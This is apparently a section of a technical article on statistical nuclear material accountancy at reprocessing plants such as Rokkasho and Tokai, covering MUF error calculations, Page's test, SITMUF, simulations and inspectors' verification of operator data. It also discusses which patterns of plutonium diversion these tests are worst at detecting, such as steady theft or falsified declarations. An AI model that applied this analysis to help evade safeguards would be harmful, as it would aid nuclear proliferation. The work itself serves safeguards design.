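Here is the calculation for an illustrative plant that receives 700 kg and sends out 700 kg in a month, each in 28 batches, with the errors given above. The plant holds 100 kg at the start and end of the month, measured to 2 percent. The example assumes the operator uses separate instruments for input and output, and the errors in the two inventories are unrelated, so the last term of the formula is zero.

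1. **Random error of the transfers.** 0.125 × √28 = 0.66 kg for the input, and the same for the output.
2. **Systematic error of the transfers.** 700 × 0.003 = 2.1 kg for each.
3. **Error of the inventories.** 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 kg for each.
4. **Sum of the squares.** 2 × 0.66² + 2 × 2.1² + 2 × 2.0² = 0.9 + 8.8 + 8.0 = 17.7.
5. **σMUF.** √17.7 = 4.2 kg.

The next step is to choose how large a MUF should raise an alarm. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) explains that the threshold follows from the false-alarm rate the inspectors will accept. On a bell curve, 5 percent of values are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent the threshold is 1.645 × 4.2 kg = 6.9 kg.

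Now suppose that someone removes 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, during the month. MUF will then vary around 8 kg instead of zero, with the same spread. It will exceed 6.9 kg unless measurement error lowers it by more than 1.1 kg, or about a quarter of σMUF. The bell curve gives a 60 percent chance of an alarm.

This is well short of what the IAEA's advisers recommended. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives their recommendation as a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection with less than 5 percent false alarms. For a 95 percent chance, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, or 3.29σ in all, which is 13.8 kg in this example. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the operator would have to reduce σMUF to 2.4 kg.

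Closing the balance more often reduces σMUF, because less plutonium passes through in each period:

| Period | Input and output | σMUF | Alarm above | Chance of catching 8 kg lost in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 700 kg each | 4.2 kg | 6.9 kg | 60% |
| Week | 175 kg each | 3.0 kg | 4.9 kg | 85% |
| Day | 25 kg each | 2.8 kg | 4.7 kg | 88% |

(Illustrative, with the same percentage errors as in the month.)

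Shortening the balance period from months to weeks helps a good deal, but shortening it further to days barely helps. The two inventories together contribute 2.8 kg to the error however short the period is, so beyond a certain point the operator gains more from measuring the evaporator better than from measuring it more often. More balances also mean more chances of a false alarm, which any test on a whole series has to take into account.

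Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 1990 that a weekly physical inventory would be enough to detect the sudden loss of 8 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. The operator therefore has to rely on a running inventory, and the result depends on its accuracy.

### Why one month's error affects the next

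The closing inventory of one period is also the opening inventory of the next, so an error in measuring it pushes the two periods' balances in opposite directions. If the operator measures 98 kg at the end of March when the plant holds 100 kg, March's MUF will be 2 kg too high. April starts from the same wrong figure, so its MUF will be 2 kg too low.

A systematic error in the transfers pushes successive balances in the same direction. If the input tank reads 0.3 percent too high, the error adds 2.1 kg to MUF every month from March until someone recalibrates the tank. Avenhaus and colleagues attribute the correlation between successive balances to shared inventories and persistent systematic errors.

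The formula in Sandia National Laboratories' *Covariance Matrix* shows how far the two effects offset each other. In the example, neighbouring months have a correlation of about 0.27. Months further apart share no inventory, so only the systematic errors link them, and the correlation rises to 0.50. If the operator recalibrated independently every month, neighbouring months would have a correlation of about −0.23, and months further apart would have none.

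If the calibrations stay the same all year, σMUF for the year is far higher than 14.6 kg, the figure obtained by treating the twelve balances as independent and multiplying the monthly 4.2 kg by √12.

### Twelve months

Over twelve months of the same operation, 8,400 kg enters the plant and 8,400 kg leaves. Only the first and last inventories remain in the balance, because the eleven in between each appear once as a closing inventory and once as an opening one, and cancel. The random errors of the transfers grow by a factor of √12. The systematic errors grow by a factor of 12 if the calibrations never change, or √12 if each month has its own calibration.

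| | Same calibrations all year | Independent calibrations each month |
|---|---|---|
| Random error, both streams | 3.2 kg | 3.2 kg |
| Systematic error, both streams | 35.6 kg | 10.3 kg |
| First and last inventories | 2.8 kg | 2.8 kg |
| **σMUF for the year** | **35.9 kg** | **11.2 kg** |
| Alarm above | 59 kg | 18 kg |
| Chance of catching 8 kg lost over the year | 8% | 18% |

(Illustrative. As before, the squares of the errors add, and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent.)

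If the calibrations stay the same all year, σMUF is about 36 kg, nearly all of it from systematic errors. If a thief took 8 kg in small amounts over the year, the alarm would go off about 8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything. The balance would therefore be almost no help in detecting a loss of this size.

Independent calibrations would reduce σMUF to about 11 kg and raise the chance of detection to about 18 percent, which is still poor. Few plants could recalibrate everything every month, and it would be especially hard at Rokkasho, where many of the tanks are now in closed cells. New calibrations also may not be fully independent, because a laboratory that uses the same reference material each time repeats any error in that material.

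### Miller's estimate for Rokkasho

Miller made his own estimate of what a yearly balance could detect at Rokkasho in the same 1990 paper, while the plant was still being planned. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports the method and the result. Miller used a quantity that the IAEA then called the expected accountancy capability, E:

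**E = 3.29 × relative measurement uncertainty × plutonium throughput**

As in the monthly example, the multiple of 3.29 corresponds to a 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Miller took the uncertainty to be 1 percent, the IAEA's figure for reprocessing plants. The result was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

Lyman explains the 246 kg as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could be 95 percent certain that it was not measurement error. That is slightly too strict, because the alarm would go off at a measured loss of half that amount, 123 kg. An actual loss of 246 kg would set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, a loss of 123 kg half the time, and a loss of 8 kg about 6 percent of the time.

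The 246 kg estimate implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. JNFL's present ratio of plutonium to spent fuel gives 6.4 tonnes, which would reduce the estimate to about 211 kg. The 1 percent figure matters much more, because σMUF was only 0.43 percent of the throughput in the illustrative year. If Miller's figure is right, the example is too optimistic by a factor of two.

The IAEA explains that it set its plant-wide figures for expected uncertainty in the 1970s and has never revised them, and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago. Kuperman and colleagues argue that nothing had improved since Miller wrote, because the figure was still 1 percent in 2001, but a figure that nobody updated is not evidence that measurements failed to improve.

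### What the current target values imply

The IAEA publishes International Target Values, which give a random and a systematic error for each kind of measurement, instead of revising its figures for whole plants. An ordinary plant laboratory or an inspector should be able to achieve these values under normal conditions. The IAEA describes them as a goal and a reference, with no regulatory force. To set them, it starts from a database of more than 30 years of measurements, which pairs inspectors' results with operators' declarations for the same material. Experts from laboratories, plants and authorities then review the estimates.

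For the plutonium entering a large new reprocessing plant, the relevant values are:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in the input tank | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Density | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Taking the sample | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium content, by mass spectrometry | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Combined** | **0.37%** | **0.30%** |

(The last line is arithmetic, assuming that the four errors are independent.)

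The systematic total is the same as in the worked example. In an older plant, the target for volume is 0.3 percent random and 0.2 percent systematic, which would bring the totals to 0.47 and 0.35 percent. A better input tank therefore makes little difference to the yearly balance, because sampling and analysis account for most of the systematic error. The volume uncertainty of 0.05 percent that Ehinger and Johnson report for Rokkasho's best vessels is as good as the IAEA's target for random error, but measuring volume precisely doesn't correct for water lost from a sample on the way to the laboratory. The IAEA attributes the 0.2 percent systematic error in sampling to this evaporation, which occurs when air lifts the solution out of the tank, so calibrating the tank more often would not remove the error.

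If the illustrative plant met these targets for both streams and gave its mass spectrometers an independent calibration every month, but changed nothing else, its σMUF for the year would fall from 36 kg to about 28 kg. This is a much smaller drop than the one in the table, where σMUF falls to 11 kg.

If the operator measured the output as purified solution, for which the targets are tighter, the same values would give Rokkasho a σMUF of roughly 22 kg a year at full capacity. The input would contribute a systematic error of about 19 kg and the output about 10 kg, and the random errors would be small. The loss detectable with 95 percent confidence would be about 72 kg, or nine significant quantities, which is a third of what Miller's 1 percent gives for the same throughput. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be about 10 percent.

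This estimate is probably too low for a working plant. It leaves out hold-up and any error in the final inventory, and the IAEA has not yet set a systematic error for sampling the product solution. It also leaves out waste, which Lyman reports as one of Miller's main worries. The targets for liquid waste are loose, with systematic errors of 5 percent for sampling and 7 percent for analysis, but if 1 percent of the plutonium went into the waste, these errors would raise σMUF by less than 1 kg. Plutonium in the waste that nobody measures properly, such as specks of fuel left in the hulls, is a greater danger because no percentage in the formula covers it.

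Both figures are far above the σMUF of 2.4 kg, about 0.04 percent of the throughput, needed to detect the loss of 8 kg reliably. No target for measuring plutonium is that strict, even for a single laboratory step.

### Tokai's missing error estimates

All these calculations assume that the operator knows its own errors. Tokai's operator did not when inspectors began using NRTA there.

Several things in the plant's history probably contributed. An operator can estimate random error by repeating a measurement, but to find a systematic error it needs an independent comparison, such as a certified standard or a result from a second laboratory or an inspector. Such comparisons were scarce in Tokai's early years, because the IAEA made few independent measurements and often lacked the instruments for them. The plant also had little to copy from elsewhere. European specialists drew up the first target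 values in 1979, but only for laboratory analysis. The IAEA's first list, which also covered volumes and masses, appeared in 1993, after NRTA had started at Tokai.

The plant's age and its retrofitted instruments made the job harder. Hold-up also changed with operating conditions, so a single error estimate would not have been valid for long. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that operators estimate the random and systematic errors of every measurement that enters the accounts, from sampling to weighing, and update those estimates periodically.

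A wrong estimate leaves MUF itself unchanged. It changes the threshold, and with it the meaning of an alarm. In the illustrative month, the true systematic error of each stream was 0.3 percent. The following table shows what happens if the operator believes it is something else:

| Systematic error the operator assumes | Calculated σMUF | Alarm above | Actual false-alarm rate | Actual chance of catching 8 kg |
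|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 kg | 5.2 kg | 11% | 75% |
| 0.3% (correct) | 4.2 kg | 6.9 kg | 5% | 60% |
| 0.6% | 6.6 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.5% | 24% |

An operator that underestimates its instruments' measurement error gets twice as many false alarms as it expects. Over a year with unchanged calibrations, the same mistake would raise the false-alarm rate to 28 percent. Inspectors who keep finding nothing behind the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

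The opposite mistake, overestimating the error, is harder to notice because it makes the accounts look better. An operator who puts the error at 0.6 percent will almost never have to explain an alarm, but will miss three out of four losses of 8 kg. The operator has a motive to overestimate, and would have a stronger one if it were helping to divert plutonium. Inspectors can compare the operator's figures with the target values, but those describe a typical laboratory under normal conditions, so a larger error might well be genuine at an old plant like Tokai. The inspectors would need their own measurements to find out.

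## Testing a series of balances for a loss

Monthly balances give inspectors twelve chances a year to notice a loss, but each test can also raise a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent.

Inspectors can control this by setting a false-alarm budget. They decide what chance of a false alarm they will accept over the whole period, for example 5 percent, and share it among the tests. Each test then needs a higher threshold:

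| Balances in the period | Chance of a false alarm at 5% per test | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645σ |
| 12 | 46% | 2.63σ |
| 20 | 64% | 2.80σ |
| 60 | 95% | 3.14σ |

(Arithmetic, for independent balances.)

The higher threshold makes each test less sensitive. In the illustrative month, where σMUF was 4.2 kg, dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among twelve balances raises the threshold from 6.9 kg to 11.1 kg. The chance of detecting 8 kg lost within the month falls from 60 to 23 percent.

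Testing each balance separately also misses patterns across balances. A MUF of one σMUF six months in a row would be very unlikely by chance, but none of the six balances would raise an alarm on its own. Statisticians have therefore developed tests that combine the balances.

### Cumulative MUF

The simplest way to combine balances is to add them up:

**CUMUF_k = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUF_k**

As in the yearly balance, the intermediate inventories cancel, so the cumulative MUF equals the MUF of a single balance from the first inventory to the latest. It is an estimate of how much material is missing. Inspectors compare it with a threshold after each period. If it exceeds the threshold, they raise an alarm at once, but they must wait until the last balance to conclude that nothing is missing.

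Because successive sums share most of their data, each test can have a slightly higher false-alarm rate than independent tests could for the same total. In a two-balance example by Avenhaus and colleagues, each test could have a rate of 3.2 percent for a total of 5 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent if the tests were independent.

How much the adding helps depends on calibration. Suppose someone takes 2 kg a month from the illustrative plant:

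| | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium taken | 2 kg | 12 kg | 24 kg |
| σ of CUMUF, same calibrations throughout | 4.2 kg | 18.2 kg | 35.9 kg |
| Loss as a multiple of σ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| σ of CUMUF, independent calibrations each month | 4.2 kg | 8.1 kg | 11.2 kg |
| Loss as a multiple of σ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With independent calibrations, the loss gradually becomes distinguishable from the measurement error. If the calibrations never change, their error grows as fast as the loss, so waiting beyond the first few months makes the loss almost no easier to detect.

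### Removing the correlation between periods

Successive balances are correlated, which makes it harder to work out the false-alarm rate of a test that uses them all. The standardized independently transformed MUF, or SITMUF, removes the correlation. For each new balance, the inspector predicts the MUF from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides what is left by its standard deviation:

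**SITMUF_i = (MUF_i − prediction from MUF₁ … MUF_{i−1}) ÷ σ of the difference**

If nothing is missing and the error estimates are right, the results are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

When the first two balances have the same σMUF, the predicted MUF for the second is the first MUF multiplied by the correlation between the two. In the illustrative plant with independent monthly calibrations, that correlation was about −0.23. Suppose the first MUF, for March, is 4.2 kg and April's is 3.0 kg. Part of March's MUF probably came from measuring the closing inventory too low, which would push April's MUF down. The prediction for April is therefore −1.0 kg, and the actual MUF is 4.0 kg higher. The standard deviation of this difference is 4.1 kg, so April's SITMUF is nearly 1.0. Dividing April's MUF by σMUF alone would have given 0.7.

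K. B. Stewart derived the same transformation in 1958 for a different purpose. He wanted the best estimate of the inventory at the start of a period, so he combined the measured inventory with the book inventory, giving more weight to whichever was more certain. According to Avenhaus and colleagues, later researchers reached the same result using the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

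The transformation has a serious weakness when calibrations stay the same. If every balance so far has come out 2 kg too high, the prediction for the next one moves towards 2 kg, because a constant calibration error would make that balance too high by the same amount. A thief who takes 2 kg every period from the start produces the same pattern, so the transformation subtracts most of the theft as if it were calibration error.

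### Page's test

E. S. Page published his test in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a manager wants to know quickly when a production line has gone wrong. It is a running sum that can't fall below zero:

**P_i = max(P_{i−1} + y_i − k, 0)**

Here y_i is the latest standardized balance, usually the SITMUF, and k is a fixed amount that the inspector subtracts each time. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm follows when P rises above a threshold h. Here are eight invented balances, with k = 0.5 and h = 3:

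| Balance | y | Previous P + y − 0.5 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.7 | **3.7: alarm** |

No single value is above 1.645, so eight separate tests at that threshold would have found nothing.

The reset to zero matters because a plant's early balances may happen to be negative. In an ordinary cumulative sum, a later loss would first have to offset that negative total. Bourazas explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) that a negative sum means only that recent data look normal, so the test can safely discard it.

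A steady loss tends to accumulate in P only if it adds more than k to each balance. The usual rule, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* also gives, is to set k at half the loss one wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the target is a loss of one standard deviation per period, or about 4.2 kg a month in the illustrative plant. Someone who took 8 kg evenly over a year would remove only 0.16 standard deviations a month, and P would keep falling back to zero. A smaller k would let such a loss accumulate, but random errors would accumulate too, so h would have to be higher. Inspectors can run two Page's tests on the same balances, one with a small k for slow losses and one with a larger k for sudden ones.

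The threshold h is a compromise between false alarms and speed:

| h | Average number of balances between false alarms | Average number needed to detect a steady loss of 1σ per period | The same, testing each balance separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 336 | 8 | 25 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | 52 |

(Standard approximations for independent, normally distributed values and k = 0.5. The last column uses a threshold with the same false-alarm frequency.)

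With twelve balances a year, h = 3 would give a false alarm about once a decade. Cutting the false alarm rate to an eighth of that would delay detection by only four balances, compared with 40 if each balance were tested separately.

These averages assume an endless series of balances, but inspectors usually have a budget for a fixed period. They can find h for that period by simulation:

1. Generate a year of balances on a computer, with realistic measurement errors and no loss.
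2. Apply the transformation and Page's test, and record the highest value P reaches.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Set h at the level that P exceeds in 5 percent of the simulated years.

Running the simulation again with a loss added gives the chance of detecting that loss. Both this result and the SITMUF itself are only as reliable as the error estimates used to calculate them.

The software can introduce errors too. Sandia's MAPIT program applies Page's test to the SITMUF, but the code printed in its documentation appears to add the previous y where the formula adds the previous P. With the eight balances above, that version would end at 0.9 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.9 and raise no alarm.

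### What more balances can't guarantee

Page's test can find a run of small losses, but in 1981 Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech proved that frequent balances don't improve the overall chance of catching a thief who can choose how to spread the loss over time. Against such a thief, the best test of whether anything is missing uses only the total MUF for the whole period.

Their result follows from two facts. The first is that the total MUF depends on how much is missing and not on when it disappeared. For a loss M and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the chance of detection is therefore the same for every pattern of theft:

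**Chance of detection = Φ(M ÷ σ_total − 1.645)**

Φ stands for the share of a bell curve below the given value, and σ_total is the standard deviation of the total MUF.

Second, no test does better than the total MUF against one particular pattern of theft. If inspectors knew the pattern in advance, the best test would be a weighted sum of the balances, with weights that depend on the pattern and on how the errors are correlated. A thief can choose amounts that make all the weights equal, and the best test is then the total MUF. In a plant that runs steadily, this means taking almost the same amount in every period.

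So inspectors who test the total are guaranteed a certain chance of detection, and no test can do better against a thief who spreads the loss evenly. For 8 kg taken over a year from the illustrative plant with unchanged calibrations, that chance is 8 percent, and closing the balance every week would not change it.

Frequent balances can still give an earlier warning than a yearly one, but the tests that warn earliest are not the ones most likely to detect a loss in the end. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a German paper on the choice of test, concludes that no procedure can be best at both.

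The guarantee also covers only the worst case. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated the probability of detecting a loss of 19.9 kg over two balance periods. Testing the total gives a probability of 95 percent, however the loss is split between the periods. Testing the transformed balances separately gives 88 percent if the thief takes half in each period, but 99.9 percent if the thief takes it all in the second.

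The difference can be much larger with more balances. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, simulated 25 balances and searched every run of consecutive ones for a loss. This made 325 overlapping tests, and the team set the alarm threshold by simulation to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5 percent. When three standard deviations' worth of material disappeared in a single period, the search raised an alarm in 53 percent of cases. The total of all 25 balances would have done so in about 7 percent. An inspector who somehow knew which balance to test would have caught the loss 91 percent of the time, so not knowing the pattern was expensive too. (The last two percentages are arithmetic on the paper's error figures.)

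The proof by Avenhaus and Jaech assumes that:

- the measurement errors follow a normal distribution,
- inspectors know the size of the errors and how they are correlated,
- the operator's data are honest, and
- the thief can spread the loss over the whole period.

Normally distributed errors are a reasonable assumption for a sum of many measurements, as long as nobody makes a gross mistake such as mixing up two samples. The assumption that the errors are known did not hold at Tokai, because the operator had no reliable figures for them. Testing the total at least requires only one figure, σ_total, while the SITMUF requires one for every balance and every pair of balances. Inspectors cannot assume that the operator's data are honest, so they test the operator's measurements against their own.

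Whether a thief could spread the loss that evenly depends on who the thief is. A state that wants a bomb within a month or two can't wait a year for its plutonium. An employee with regular access to the same glovebox might find it easiest to steal a small, constant amount, and would not need to know any statistics to choose that pattern.

### Sixty simulated balances

Avenhaus and colleagues tested how much the pattern matters on a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, a quarter more than Rokkasho. They simulated 60 balances, each covering five working days. The operator never recalibrates, and the input measurement has a systematic error of 1 percent. σMUF is 4 kg for one balance and 154 kg for the total of all 60. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

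The following table gives the chance of detecting a loss of 50 kg, except in the last row:

| When the plutonium disappears | Cumulative MUF | Page's test on MUF | Page's test on transformed MUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Evenly over periods 1 to 40 | 12% | 9% | 99.8% |
| Evenly over periods 11 to 50 | 7% | 9% | 96% |
| Evenly over periods 21 to 60 | 6% | 9% | 99.9% |
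| In two blocks of six periods | 6 to 9% | 9% | 99.9% |
| 500 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 90% | 94% | 26% |

The transformed test detects a 50 kg theft almost every time if the theft starts or stops during the 60 periods. If the theft continues evenly from beginning to end, the test does no better than chance. Even when the thief takes 500 kg this way, which is more than a significant quantity every five working days, the test misses it three times out of four.

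The theft from period 1 to period 40 shows why. While it continues, it looks like a calibration error, and the transformed test barely responds to it. The balances change when the theft stops, and on average the alarm comes around the 50th balance, ten periods after the last removal. With the two blocks of thefts, the alarm comes within about five balances of the first block.

These results confirm what Avenhaus and Jaech proved, but they also show that the guarantee is of little use when calibrations never change. Testing the total guarantees only a 9 percent chance of detecting a 50 kg loss. A transformed test's chance falls that low only if a thief follows almost exactly the pattern of removals that the test is worst at detecting.

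The figures above 90 percent are probably too good for a real plant. A loss of 50 kg over 40 periods is 1.25 kg per period, about half a percent of the 251 kg the model plant receives each period. A half-percent shift in the input measurement would therefore change each balance by about as much as the loss. An ordinary recalibration could easily cause such a shift, which is only half the systematic error the simulation assumes. Inspectors could allow for a recalibration they knew about, but a drifting gauge or an unreported change in a laboratory's reference material could look like a theft. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the transformed tests would cope with such changes.

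The Los Alamos statisticians Burr and Hamada later compared yearly and more frequent tests in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013), allowing for uncertainty about the errors and their correlations. In a 2014 paper, they applied a pair of Page-type tests either to the SITMUF or to what remains after fitting a time-series model to the balances. The time-series approach depends less on the operator's error estimates. But if someone was already stealing during the period used to fit the model, its baseline would presumably include the theft.

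Avenhaus and colleagues recommend combining a test on the cumulative sum of MUF with one on the transformed values, because each can detect the loss patterns that the other is worst at detecting. Inspectors could allow each test half of the total false-alarm rate, or 2.5 percent. Avenhaus and colleagues advise against running every available test at once, because the false-alarm rate would then be uncontrolled. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* describes a program that applied three tests to a series of balances at a false-alarm rate chosen by the user.

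Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center built a simulator of a large MOX fuel plant to make a similar comparison for powder, between tests on MUF and tests on transformed MUF. In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues expect the transformed values to be relatively sensitive because they eliminate unknown bias. The Karlsruhe results suggest that this holds for a theft that starts partway through, but one under way from the beginning would be part of the bias and so would be eliminated with it.

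### Eight kilograms in simulation

The smallest loss in the Karlsruhe simulations was 30 kg, nearly four significant quantities. Cipiti, in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems* (2011), simulated the loss of 8 kg from a computer model of a reprocessing plant, using a version of Page's test that corrects for bias. He varied the accuracy with which the operator could measure plutonium at the front end of the plant, before the input accountability tank, and looked for the slowest theft the test could still detect:

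| Random and systematic error, each | Longest theft of 8 kg that the test detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4 hours |
| 5% | about 8 hours |
| 1% | about 320 hours |
| 0.5% | about 640 hours |

The test improves most when the error in measuring the inventory falls from 5 to 1 percent. The front end of a large plant may hold 150 kg of plutonium, and 5 percent of that is about 8 kg, so the inventory error alone can hide the whole theft. Even with an error of 0.5 percent, the test fails to detect a theft spread over more than about four weeks.

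Cipiti got better results for the chemical process area. He assumed errors of 0.2 percent for the tanks that hold most of the plutonium and 10 percent for everything else. The test detected a loss of 8 kg before the thief had taken half of it, whether the theft was spread over 24 hours or 1,200 hours (50 days). These results are consistent with the poor figures for a yearly balance, because 50 days is much less than a year and the random error Cipiti assumed for every large tank is below the IAEA's target for the sampling step alone.

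### Removing uranium at Barnwell

None of these simulations includes a blocked dip tube or a broken flow meter. In 1980, engineers at the Barnwell plant tested near-real-time accountancy on real equipment and deliberately removed material to see whether the accounts would show it. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes five runs of about a week each.

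The engineers pumped a solution containing 400 to 500 kg of natural uranium, used in place of plutonium, around the plant's plutonium purification section in a closed loop. A program from Los Alamos used hourly data, mostly from the plant's process-control instruments, to calculate balances for several overlapping parts of the process, and then tested runs of consecutive balances for a loss.

After two runs to check the equipment and collect normal data, the deliberate removals were:

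| Run | Who knew the timing | Sudden removals | Slow removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone | 17, from 0.25 to 5 kg | 4, at 0.2 to 0.6 kg an hour |
| 4 | Not the accounting staff | 3, from 0.3 to 1.2 kg | 2, at 0.5 kg an hour |
| 5 | A demonstration for government contractors | 1, of 0.25 kg | 1, at 0.85 kg an hour |

In one series during the third run, the engineers took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg from a storage tank. The two largest removals set off strong alarms, and the other three set off none when the program tested the balances one at a time. The program estimated the two largest losses at 6.0 and 3.1 kg, which was 15 to 20 percent too high. The laboratory's analysis of the removed solution gave a different concentration from the tank's instruments.

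The fourth run shows most clearly why it helps to combine balances. On the chart of single balances, the only prominent feature came from one concentration reading that was much too low. The cumulative sum had three clear upward trends over about 100 hours. Two came from the slow removals, which the accounting staff had not known about in advance. The third came from uranium that had escaped into the waste unmeasured. All three produced strong alarms, and the staff could not have distinguished the removals from the waste loss using the statistics alone.

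In the fifth run a flow meter had problems, so the team calculated the flow from the falling level in the feed tank. Even so, the program estimated a loss of 24 kg over about a day, and the plant's records showed that the engineers had removed 21 kg. Without the tank-level readings, the team might well have missed the removal or found a false loss.

These are real detections with ordinary instruments, including some where the accounting staff did not know when to look. But Cobb and colleagues present only a sample of their results, so there is no overall detection rate to compare with a false-alarm budget. Each slow removal took about a day, so it would count as a sudden loss in a monthly balance. The runs were also too short for a calibration error to build up over months, as it would in a yearly balance.

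### The field test at Tokai

Japan ran a full-scale field test of the method at Tokai, an operating plutonium plant, from September to December 1985. The test used a data system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute that let staff analyse the series of MUF values on the spot. *An NRTA data processing system*, the institute's report on the improved version, concludes that the system would provide sufficient information under real plant conditions.

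That conclusion concerns data processing and does not establish how often the tests would detect a theft. Four months is also too short to show whether a plant's systematic errors stay constant for a year, as the transformed tests require. If the plant's error figures were wrong, the SITMUF would no longer have a standard deviation of 1, and both k and h would be wrong for it.

### Machine learning

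A plant collects far more data than its balances use, and some researchers hope that machine learning could find signs of a loss in the unused data. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, concludes that machine learning could also reduce the number of expensive laboratory analyses, but that good results require a particular sensor calibration and experimental setup. He also identifies measurement uncertainty as an important limit on how well accountancy performs.

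A program that learns what normal operation looks like has much the same difficulty as the SITMUF. After a recalibration, the data will differ from the data it learned from, even when nothing is missing. If somebody was already stealing during the training period, the program will learn the theft as part of normal operation. Real examples of theft to train on are very scarce, so researchers have to simulate or stage them.

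Recent studies have mostly avoided these problems by looking at reactors. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation* (2025) tested an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm detected disturbances that the researchers had deliberately introduced at a small research reactor, and they propose adding it to existing methods. Williams, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Diversion in a Realistic Heat Pipe Microreactor*, trained a program on labelled examples to recognize the removal of nuclear material from a very small reactor. Both reactors use solid fuel that stays in place, so neither study had to separate a slow loss from a calibration error in tonnes of flowing solution.

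## Getting the operator's data to the inspectors and verifying it

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated from figures the operator supplies. An operator who has taken plutonium, or is helping the state to take it, can therefore report false figures that balance.

Suppose the operator of the invented plant that ended its month 1.5 kg short had diverted 8 kg and reported it as product. The plant reported an output of 655.0 kg, but its true output was 647.0 kg, which would have given a MUF of 9.5 kg. The extra 8 kg in the report brings MUF back to 1.5 kg, so no test of a series of MUFs will find the loss.

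International inspectors therefore check the figures before they use them. *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) describes the agreed procedure. The operator produces all the data for the balance, and the inspectors compare them with their own measurements. If measurement error could explain the differences, the inspectors use the operator's figures to close the balance.

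### The difference statistic

Inspectors rarely have time to remeasure everything, so they measure a random sample and scale up the result. The difference statistic, D, estimates how much the operator has overstated a whole group of similar items:

**D = N × average of (operator's value − inspectors' value)**

N is the number of items in the group, and the average covers only the n items in the sample. Suppose the plant reported its output as 25 batches of 26.20 kg, and each batch really contained 0.32 kg less. The inspectors measure five:

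| Batch | Operator's value | Inspectors' value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.20 kg | 25.65 kg | 0.55 kg |
| 8 | 26.20 kg | 26.08 kg | 0.12 kg |
| 12 | 26.20 kg | 25.82 kg | 0.38 kg |
| 17 | 26.20 kg | 26.03 kg | 0.17 kg |
| 21 | 26.20 kg | 25.77 kg | 0.43 kg |
| **Average** | | | **0.33 kg** |

D is 25 × 0.33 = 8.25 kg, close to the 8 kg that is missing.

Whether this raises an alarm depends on the errors of both parties. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, describe two tests. One compares each item's difference with three standard deviations of a single difference. The other compares D with three times its own standard deviation, σ_D. For equal batches with a total of T, their formula reduces to:

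**σ_D² = T²(r²/n + s²)**

Here r² is the sum of the squares of the operator's and inspectors' random errors, and s² is the same sum for their systematic errors. If each party has a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.3 percent, the threshold for a single batch is 0.65 kg, and none of the five differences reaches it. σ_D is 3.5 kg, so the threshold for D is 10.4 kg, which D does not reach.

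Measuring all 25 batches would reduce σ_D only to 2.9 kg, because a larger sample does not reduce systematic error. The inspectors could instead keep the sample as it is and lower the threshold to 1.645σ_D, or 5.7 kg. They would catch this falsification, but would have false alarms in 5 percent of tests instead of about one in 740.

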